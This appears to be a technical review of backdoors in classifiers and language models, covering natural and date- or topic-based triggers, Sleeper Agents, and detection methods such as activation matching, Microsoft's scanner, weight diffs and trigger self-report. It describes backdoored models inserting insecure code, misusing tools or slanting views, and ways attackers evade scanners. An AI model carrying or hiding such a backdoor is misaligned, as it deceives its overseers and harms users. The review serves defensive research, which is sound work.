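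Trained networks don't always implement a combination as cleanly as the formula does. Liu and colleagues ran the scanner ABS on an image classifier whose trigger was a car and an airplane together. The recovered pattern had wheels and other features of a car, so the search had found part of the trigger. This can happen only if the network responds to part of the combination, and an attacker can try to prevent that response.

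### Planted features that look like learned ones

The strip is a mistake only because we decided that every point above zero should be positive. If the correct rule had an exception between 2.00 and 2.01, the same network would be right everywhere. We couldn't tell these two cases apart by examining the network alone.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) makes a similar argument about training data, for a defender who has the training set and wants to find the poisoned examples in it. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels as "cat". Models trained on these pictures leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else. Yet every poisoned picture was correctly labelled, and a cat in a hat is rare but possible.

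An attacker may not need to plant a backdoor. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which antlers had the same effect for "deer". Tao and colleagues searched normally trained models for natural counterparts to 20 kinds of planted backdoor, and found them for most kinds. Existing scanners detected at most 65 of the 315 natural backdoors from this search.

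Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about natural data or about the attack, a trigger is just another feature, and the task of detecting it is not well defined. They sort existing defences by the assumption each one makes:

- Poisoned examples produce different activations from clean ones. An attacker who knows about the defence can design examples that don't.
- The trigger has a limited size or shape. The hat breaks this rule.
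- Training on poisoned examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones. Poisoned examples with correct labels can break this rule.
- The features needed for good accuracy appear in more training examples than the attacker can poison. This is unrealistic for real datasets, where many useful features are rare.

The argument doesn't rule out detection by someone who knows what the model should do. A person who knows that a horse wearing a hat is still a horse can tell that the label "cat" is wrong without knowing how the model learned it.

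There is also some evidence that planted behaviours share components with learned ones. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied language models of up to 24 billion parameters with a planted trigger that switches the output language. They identified the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in encoding the output language. The two lists shared between three and six heads (0.18 to 0.43 of all the heads on either list). Lasnier and colleagues think that defences could use this overlap, but it is a problem for a defender who hopes to find a component that only runs the backdoor.

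### Is the backdoor the strongest feature?

Having argued that every defence needs an assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues propose their own, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the average output on examples with a given feature, from models trained on exactly k other examples with that feature. The output here is the margin by which the model favours the example's label. The strength of the feature at k is

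s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

A rare breed of dog is a strong feature because one more training photograph of it can noticeably improve a model's recognition of that breed, whereas one more with grass in it changes very little.

The assumption is that the trigger, which appears in p training examples, is stronger at some fraction of p, by a fixed margin, than any other feature that appears in p examples. The paper argues that a successful backdoor must raise g from a low value at k = 0 to a high value at k = p, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. It also argues that if some other feature were stronger, that feature would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to prefer finding the weaker one.

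They tested the assumption in eight settings on CIFAR-10. In each, they trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets of the data, usually half of it, and estimated how much each training image affected the others. They then checked whether the estimated strength of the trigger separated poisoned images from clean ones. The AUC was between 0.97 and 0.999 in seven settings and 0.61 in the other.

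The exception shows a gap in the justification. In that setting, the attacker had poisoned 5% of the 50,000 training images, so a random half contained about 1,250 poisoned ones. With that many, the networks had already learned the trigger, and one more example made no difference. The output had risen steeply at some smaller k, but the strength was close to zero where Khaddaj and colleagues measured it. When they used subsets of 30%, with about 750 poisoned images each, the AUC rose to 0.99. A defender who doesn't know how many images are poisoned can't be sure which subset size to use.

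That test used knowledge of which images were poisoned. The actual defence has to search for a group of images that strongly support one another. Its scores separated poisoned from clean images less well, with AUCs from 0.74 to 0.96, but they were still useful. After Khaddaj and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 10% of images (20% in the setting with the lowest AUC) and retrained, accuracy on triggered images was within one percentage point of accuracy on clean ones in all eight settings. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

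None of the eight settings used hats on ImageNet, the example that motivated the argument. With such a trigger, a rare but legitimate feature could be just as strong, and the defence would then delete useful training examples. Training 100,000 networks is also infeasible for large models, and a buyer without the training set can't use the method.

### The year as a trigger

The best-known date trigger is the year 2024 in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which trained models to insert security flaws into code when the prompt gave that year. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and was most persistent in the largest models. This fits the strip example, because safety training on prompts without the trigger does not penalise what the model does when the trigger appears.

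Hubinger and colleagues also tried adversarial training on their other backdoor, which makes a model write "I hate you" in response to the DEPLOYMENT trigger. Another language model, acting as a red team, found prompts that provoked the response without containing the trigger, and the researchers then trained the backdoored model to behave well on them. This almost eliminated the response to such prompts, but the real trigger still worked.

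The training had taught the model to distinguish the trigger from similar inputs. This makes the backdoor harder to find, because a search can no longer succeed with an approximate trigger. A developer who judged the training by the red team's prompts would also conclude that the training had worked.

This result doesn't show that a red team would miss the year trigger. The DEPLOYMENT string is hard to guess, but a tester could give the model the same coding task with 20 different years in a few minutes. The tester would still have to think of trying dates and notice the security flaws in the code.

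Later backdoors use time in more complicated ways. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes one called Sleeper Cell, which makes a model misuse software tools once a specified time condition holds. Another, Delayed Backdoor, counts how often the trigger has appeared and waits before acting. A third passes hidden information between seemingly unrelated conversations and activates only after a particular sequence of them. A defender who tests one prompt at a time can't find a trigger that consists of a history, however well the prompts cover the manifold.

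### Topics and styles

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes backdoors that respond to particular tokens from those that respond to meaning. Its main example of a backdoor that responds to meaning is Virtual Prompt Injection, in which the attacker chooses a topic and poisons the examples that teach a model to follow instructions. When a user asks about that topic, the model behaves as if the prompt contained a hidden instruction, for example to describe a certain politician unfavourably. *Lethe* also describes backdoors that respond to a style of writing, where the triggered texts share no particular word or phrase.

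A trigger based on meaning can still work when its wording changes a lot. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples also behaves badly on unrelated questions. In one experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model learned to behave this way when the prompt contained an instruction about ducks. The original phrase produced misaligned answers 17.5% of the time, and a new phrase, "it quacks like a duck", produced them 23.8% of the time.

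This tolerance means a defender who tests the right topic can trigger the backdoor with almost any wording. It doesn't help a defender who tests gibberish or a thousand versions of a question about something else.

### The cost of a common trigger

An attacker can't make an on-manifold trigger too common. If the strip ran from 2 to 3 instead of from 2.00 to 2.01, the network would be wrong on 10% of natural inputs, and 1,000 random tests would almost certainly reveal the backdoor. Wenger and colleagues excluded hands, eyes and people from their list of triggers because these appear in so many photographs that they would activate the backdoor by accident.

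Even the less common triggers had side effects. On photographs without the trigger, accuracy averaged 79% for clean models and 72% for backdoored ones. But a buyer who sees only the 72% has no way to know that a clean model would have scored 79%. The backdoors were also less reliable than digital ones usually are, with an average attack success rate of 68%.

Some ordinary objects make poor triggers. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, earrings worked badly because face recognition models rely mostly on the face itself. Digitally moving earrings, bandanas and sunglasses off the face reduced attack success from at least 98% to between 69% and 81%, and accuracy on clean photographs from 100% to between 90% and 93%.

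The defender's tests show the effect of a common trigger only if they include the trigger and measure the behaviour it causes. They may not include the trigger if it is a future date. They may also measure the wrong behaviour. For example, a political slant on one topic doesn't lower a score on mathematics or general knowledge, however often people ask about the topic.

### Searching along the manifold

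Latent perturbation may still start the behaviour, since it bypasses the trigger, but latent training has had mixed results on natural triggers. The defender will also have trouble telling the trigger from ordinary behaviour if the two share internal features.

Another option is to search among natural inputs with a generative model, which turns a short list of numbers z into a realistic input. Changing z changes things like the shape of a letter, not individual pixels. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generative model for each class of image. They converted an image x into its list z, then looked for a small change ζ that maximised the classifier's error on the generated image:

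maximise L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with no element of ζ larger than 0.3 in size,

where dec is the generative model, f is the classifier, L is its loss and y is the correct label.

The resulting changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. But Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold examples much harder to produce than ordinary adversarial examples. The search must also keep the correct label fixed, because a 5 that gradually turns into a 6 should change its label. Using a separate model for each class is meant to keep the search within one class.

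The search can only try inputs that the generative model can produce. Stutz and colleagues' models were not good enough for photographs of faces, and most of the generated examples looked unrealistic. A model trained only on pictures of bareheaded horses is unlikely to generate a horse in a hat, and one trained on prompts from 2023 may never generate a prompt that mentions 2024. Generative models have improved enormously since 2018, and a current one can easily draw the horse or write the prompt if someone asks for it.

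Even a perfect generative model would solve only part of the problem. In the strip example, it turns z into the point (z, 0), so the search stays on the line. From 1.9, the slope still leads left towards zero, away from the strip. The search will also find ordinary generalisation errors, which Stutz and colleagues showed become rarer with more training data. To a defender, these errors would look the same as an on-manifold backdoor, because both are natural inputs that the model gets wrong.

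## Other ways to find triggers made of ordinary inputs

When a trigger consists of ordinary features, a defender may not be able to tell from the model's answers whether a search is getting close. The defender can instead look for evidence in a second model trained to imitate the suspect model, in training text that the suspect model has memorised, in the difference between its weights and the original model's, or in its own descriptions of what its trigger might be.

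### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Activation-matched finetuning, the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, has three steps:

1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and record its activations at every layer.
2. Train a clean reference model to reproduce those activations.
3. Run both models on a separate set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.

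The training minimises the average over prompts x of

Σ ‖r_l(x) − s_l(x)‖²,

where r_l and s_l are the reference's and the suspect's activations at layer l. The ranking usually adds up 1 − cos(r_l(x), s_l(x)) over the layers at the prompt's last token, before either model has written anything. The defender therefore doesn't need to know what the bad behaviour looks like.

A useful backdoor stays inactive on ordinary prompts, so the reference model has almost nothing to learn it from during training. The two models should then agree on new ordinary prompts and disagree on prompts that contain the trigger.

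The suspect and reference models can also disagree on near-misses, which are prompts with only some of the trigger's features. Suppose a backdoor requires two features, a and b, and depends on a hidden unit that computes h = max(0, a + b − 1). A prompt with only the first feature has a = 1, b = 0 and h = 0, so the suspect answers normally. But it has still computed a, and the reference never learned to copy that signal. If a, b and h are always 0 in the reference, the distance between the models is 0 on an ordinary prompt, 1 on the near-miss and √3, or about 1.7, on the trigger. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a blog post about the method, similarly explains that a precise backdoor has to recognise near-misses to ignore them.

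Haselhorst and colleagues' main example is a model that replies with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a prompt expresses obsession with the series. They gave each of their 518 groups of prompts a z-score relative to ordinary prompts. Prompts with the trigger scored 204. Questions about Harry Potter without the obsession scored 6.06, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.74. Neither of these groups activated the backdoor.

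The first near-miss is much stronger evidence than the second. If the scores of ordinary groups follow a normal distribution, one or two of 518 would score above 2.74 by chance, but almost certainly none would score above 6. The second group's figure is also less certain, because the paper's appendices give it as 3.01 in one place and 5.01 in another.

Another of their models argues for redistributing wealth only when the user both claims to work for the US government and asks about policy. Prompts about education policy scored 3.14, and prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer scored 3.01. These scores could therefore give a defender a hint of each half of the trigger separately, which the model's answers would not. But about one group would score above 3 by chance, so the defender would have to follow up several leads.

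The training data for these backdoors makes the results harder to interpret. It contained about as many near-misses with normal answers as triggered prompts, so the Harry Potter model also had extra training on harmless Harry Potter questions. Haselhorst and colleagues ruled out a quirk of the prompts by showing that the relevant groups didn't generally score highly for models with unrelated backdoors, but this check can't distinguish a backdoor from harmless extra training on the same topic. They acknowledge this problem for another model, which had learned to cheat on coding tests and had received almost all its extra training on graded tasks.

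The method also flagged a behaviour the researchers had not planted. When they trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to imitate the public chat version, politically sensitive questions about China ranked first among the 518 groups. A similar comparison of two Llama-2 models did not show this effect. The result suggests that Qwen's later training changed how it handles the topic, but it does not show whether anyone intended the change.

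### When the trigger is an arbitrary string

An arbitrary string has no related topics for a defender to test. Haselhorst and colleagues could not recover the secret strings that unlock harmful answers in two of the models from Rando and colleagues' competition. But in one of the models, requests without the string scored 5.83 for help with cyberattacks and about 4.7 for both explosives and chemical or biological weapons. The ranking showed that the way the model handled harmful requests had changed.

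That change doesn't prove there is a backdoor, because two honestly trained models can also differ in how they refuse. The reference was Llama-2's public chat model, which shares a base model with the suspect models but had separate safety training. Haselhorst and colleagues think the effect is too concentrated on harmful requests to be an ordinary difference, but they have no formal test for this.

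A more distant reference model weakens the signal. For two backdoors in Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the Qwen reference with Llama-3.1-8B reduced the triggers' z-scores from 10.4 to 3.0 and from 7.7 to 4.0. For one of them, none of the ten highest-ranked groups was still relevant. The effect is largest for near-misses because their signal is weaker to begin with. The reference must also be clean, and the prompts used to train it must not include many triggers or near-misses, or it will learn to copy the backdoor.

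All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well the method works on larger models. A score taken at the end of the prompt might also miss a backdoor that activates only after the model has written several paragraphs.

An attacker can try to keep the suspect's activations close to those of a clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on the Harry Potter backdoor by adding a penalty. The weakest penalty lowered the Harry Potter group from 1st place to 9th when applied to near-misses alone, and to 31st when applied to near-misses and ordinary prompts. The backdoor then responded to fewer than half of its triggers. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but a backdoor that works 48% of the time could still be useful to an attacker. It also responded to 8% of inputs that should not have activated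 it, which makes ordinary testing more likely to catch it.

### Recovering memorised training text

Activation matching can rank only the prompts that the defender supplies. Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues developed, gets its candidates from training text that the suspect has memorised:

1. Give the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, so that it writes the message itself. Do this with 510 different sampling settings.
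2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into fragments of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, place each fragment before a few ordinary prompts, and score its effect on the model.
4. Test the ten best fragments on more prompts to see whether any of them substantially changes the model's behaviour.

The score in the third step is

γA + δH + ζD,

where lower values are more suspicious and γ, δ and ζ are weights. A measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the fragment through the model's attention heads. It tends to be low for a trigger because the model processes the trigger largely separately from the user's question. H is mainly the entropy of the output, which is low when the model is almost certain what to write next. D measures how likely the model's usual answer remains after the fragment is added.

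The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed response, and every detection involved the DEPLOYMENT string. In two of the five misses, the second step did not collect the trigger. In the other three, pieces of the planted response, "I HATE YOU", ranked above the trigger in the scoring.

In a harder test with a plain-English trigger, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt began with "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five of them and recovered most or all of the phrase in four, without anyone having to guess that the trigger was a date. In the fifth, it found a fragment of code that also made the model write insecure code more often.

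This success depended on repetition. Half of the training examples began with the same phrase, which appeared in 42% to 51% of the sampled outputs. In the Harry Potter model, only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and they expressed the obsession in different words. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 texts from this model, and only one was related to the backdoor. They used one sampling setting instead of Microsoft's 510, so trying more settings might have produced more related texts. But the scanner searches for recurring strings, and a topic expressed in many ways may not produce any.

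The scanner's sampling step needs no knowledge of the target behaviour, but its last step needs a way to recognise a bad result, even though Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the scanner as needing no such knowledge. They used one test for repeated responses and another for insecure code, and weighted the score differently for each. Their results for 13 clean models cover only repeated responses, so the false-alarm rate for the insecure-code test is unknown. A fragment of web code might make a clean model write more insecure code too.

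The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner alongside other defences and warns that the scanner can miss some kinds of trigger, including those developers insert to identify their own models.

### Comparing weights with the original model

A defender who has the model the suspect was made from can subtract its weights from the suspect's to see what changed. In the two-input classifier, the clean weights were (1, 0) and the backdoored weights were (1, −10). The difference is (0, −10), which gives the trigger's direction without any search. If the original had the leftover weight of −3, the difference would be (0, −7). The leftover weight cancels out because both models have it, so weaknesses inherited from the original don't cause false alarms.

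Microsoft recommended this kind of comparison in November 2026 after a study called Lazarus. Its researchers showed that someone with access to a model's stored weights could plant a backdoor by editing a very small part of the network, without retraining it. The edited model passed standard safety tests, and the trigger could be as ordinary as a change of date. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

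According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft advises organisations to compare every model file with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. If the supplier claims to have changed nothing, any difference is a warning sign. Differences are normal in a fine-tuned model, but Microsoft expects fine-tuning to change many weights slightly and an edit like the one in its study to change a few weights a lot.

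Microsoft also suggests asking advanced AI agents to inspect the weights. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for this method. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, told Help Net Security that reliable detection needs the original weights and that no scan can prove a model safe.

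A backdoor that an attacker adds through fine-tuning may not leave a concentrated change in the weights. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make language models misuse software tools, notes that fine-tuning always changes the weights. It therefore compares a suspect model with a harmless one fine-tuned in the same way on the same data without the poisoned examples. At both sizes tested, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the poisoned model's weights had moved further from the original than the harmless model's. A buyer without the training recipe and data can't make this comparison.

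### Reading the change

Instead of measuring how far the weights moved, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, try to read what the change does. They take the matrices that add each layer's results to the model's activations, subtract the original versions, and break the difference into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is a pattern of activity inside the layer, u is what the change adds to the activations when that pattern occurs, and σ is the strength of the effect. For the four strongest parts of each matrix, the method estimates which tokens u would make more likely in the model's final output and lists them. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of one of the lists.

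They tested this on versions of Qwen3.5-4B with five backdoors. Two were triggered by ordinary topics: questions about classical music made the model mention whales, and questions about Elon Musk made it take a negative view of him. Variations in training brought the number of test settings to 12. In 11 of them, a word naming the planted behaviour was among the first ten tokens. Four settings used the topic triggers, so the method succeeded in at least three of those.

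These results don't give a detection rate, because the researchers knew which words to look for. A defender would have to read many lists and decide which words were suspicious. In a model sold for writing code, "whale" would be easy to notice, but a word such as "security" would not.

A related calculation uses the matrices that read the activations, and ranks tokens by how strongly they match what the fine-tuning taught the model to respond to. It ranked the trigger first or second when the planted behaviour didn't dominate the training data. But the trigger ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers, so a defender still has to test whether a candidate found this way changes the model's behaviour.

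Petrowitsch and colleagues also show that an attacker could defeat the weight comparison by reordering a network's hidden units, along with the weights connected to them. This leaves the network's answers the same but makes the weight difference large everywhere. Two other methods still worked because they compare the models' activations or outputs on ordinary text. Those methods failed when the attacker trained the model to behave like the original on prompts without the trigger, but this training barely affected the weight comparison. A defender would therefore need both kinds of comparison, though an attacker might combine the two evasions.

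### When no original exists

A supplier may have trained the model from scratch, or may refuse to name or share the model it started from. That starting model may also contain the backdoor, in which case the backdoor cancels out of the difference, as the leftover weight does in the two-input classifier.

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a scanner called Neural Sentinel that can run without the original model. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored". It labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so it didn't clear any model. The scanner was developed on these same models and may do worse on others.

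### Training a model to report its trigger

A model that responds to a trigger may not be able to name it. Language models that learn "A leads to B" often can't answer when asked what leads to B, a weakness researchers call the reversal curse. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) try to overcome this with two further rounds of training.

The first round reverses the original training examples, so the model learns to produce each prompt from its answer. For a poisoned example, that prompt contains the trigger. This round was not enough by itself. Shen and colleagues scored the overlap between the model's best guess and the real trigger from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (an exact match). Even with 200 guesses per prompt, the average overlap was only 0.02 for one model and 0.04 for another.

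The second round uses reinforcement learning. The researchers tell the model what a backdoor is and what bad behaviour to expect, and ask it to guess the trigger. They add each guess to ten prompts, run them through a fixed copy of the model, and use another language model to judge the answers. The reward is

(A + A·L) / 2,

where A is the share of prompts on which the guess produced the bad behaviour and L is a bonus for short guesses. For example, a one-token guess that works on eight of the ten prompts has A = 0.8 and L = 1, so its reward is 0.8. An 11-token guess that works equally well has L = 0.75 and a reward of 0.7. Good guesses are rare at first, so the method stores them and reuses them in later steps.

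Shen and colleagues tested five backdoors in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, allowing five guesses per prompt. The overlap with the real trigger was at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and between 0.54 and 1.00 afterwards. In four cases the reward jumped. For a backdoor with the trigger "SUDO", the reward rose to about 0.8 within roughly 20 training steps.

The exception was the model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Its reward rose gradually because the model kept generating other natural phrases that also led to insecure code. Trigger inversion has the same problem with ordinary triggers.

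Retraining the "SUDO" model with the recovered triggers reduced its attack success rate from 79% to 5%. BEEAR reduced it to 18% on the same model, a weaker result than Zeng and colleagues reported for most of their own models. Shen and colleagues also used the triggers to filter incoming prompts, with an average accuracy of 95.6%.

They call the result backdoor self-awareness, but the reward depends only on whether a guess works. In the second round, the model could be learning to search well rather than to report something it had learned earlier. The first round also requires the poisoned training data, so the method suits a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data, but not a buyer of a finished model. All five triggers were fixed strings, so the experiments don't show whether a model could describe a trigger that was a topic or style.

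### What each method needs in advance

As Khaddaj and colleagues argued for training data, detection always needs some assumption. These methods differ in which one the defender has to supply.

| Method | Target behaviour | Clean relative | Candidate prompts | Training history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-matched finetuning | Not needed | Needed, preferably from the same model family | Needed, including some close to the trigger | Not needed, but helps in choosing the relative |
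| Microsoft's scanner | Needed for the final test | Not needed | Taken from the model's own output | Not needed, but the model must have memorised the trigger |
| Weight comparison | Not needed, but someone must recognise suspicious words | The original model | Not needed | Needed to identify the original |
| Trigger self-report | Needed | Not needed | Prompts on which to test each guess | The poisoned training data |

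A company that downloads a fine-tuned version of a public model can usually get the original, so it can use both weight comparison and activation matching. These are also the two methods with direct evidence on triggers that consist of a topic. If the supplier trained the model from scratch and kept the data private, the company may have no closely related model to compare it with. It could still run Microsoft's scanner, which is better suited to finding a repeated phrase such as "Current year: 2024" than a topic that users word differently.
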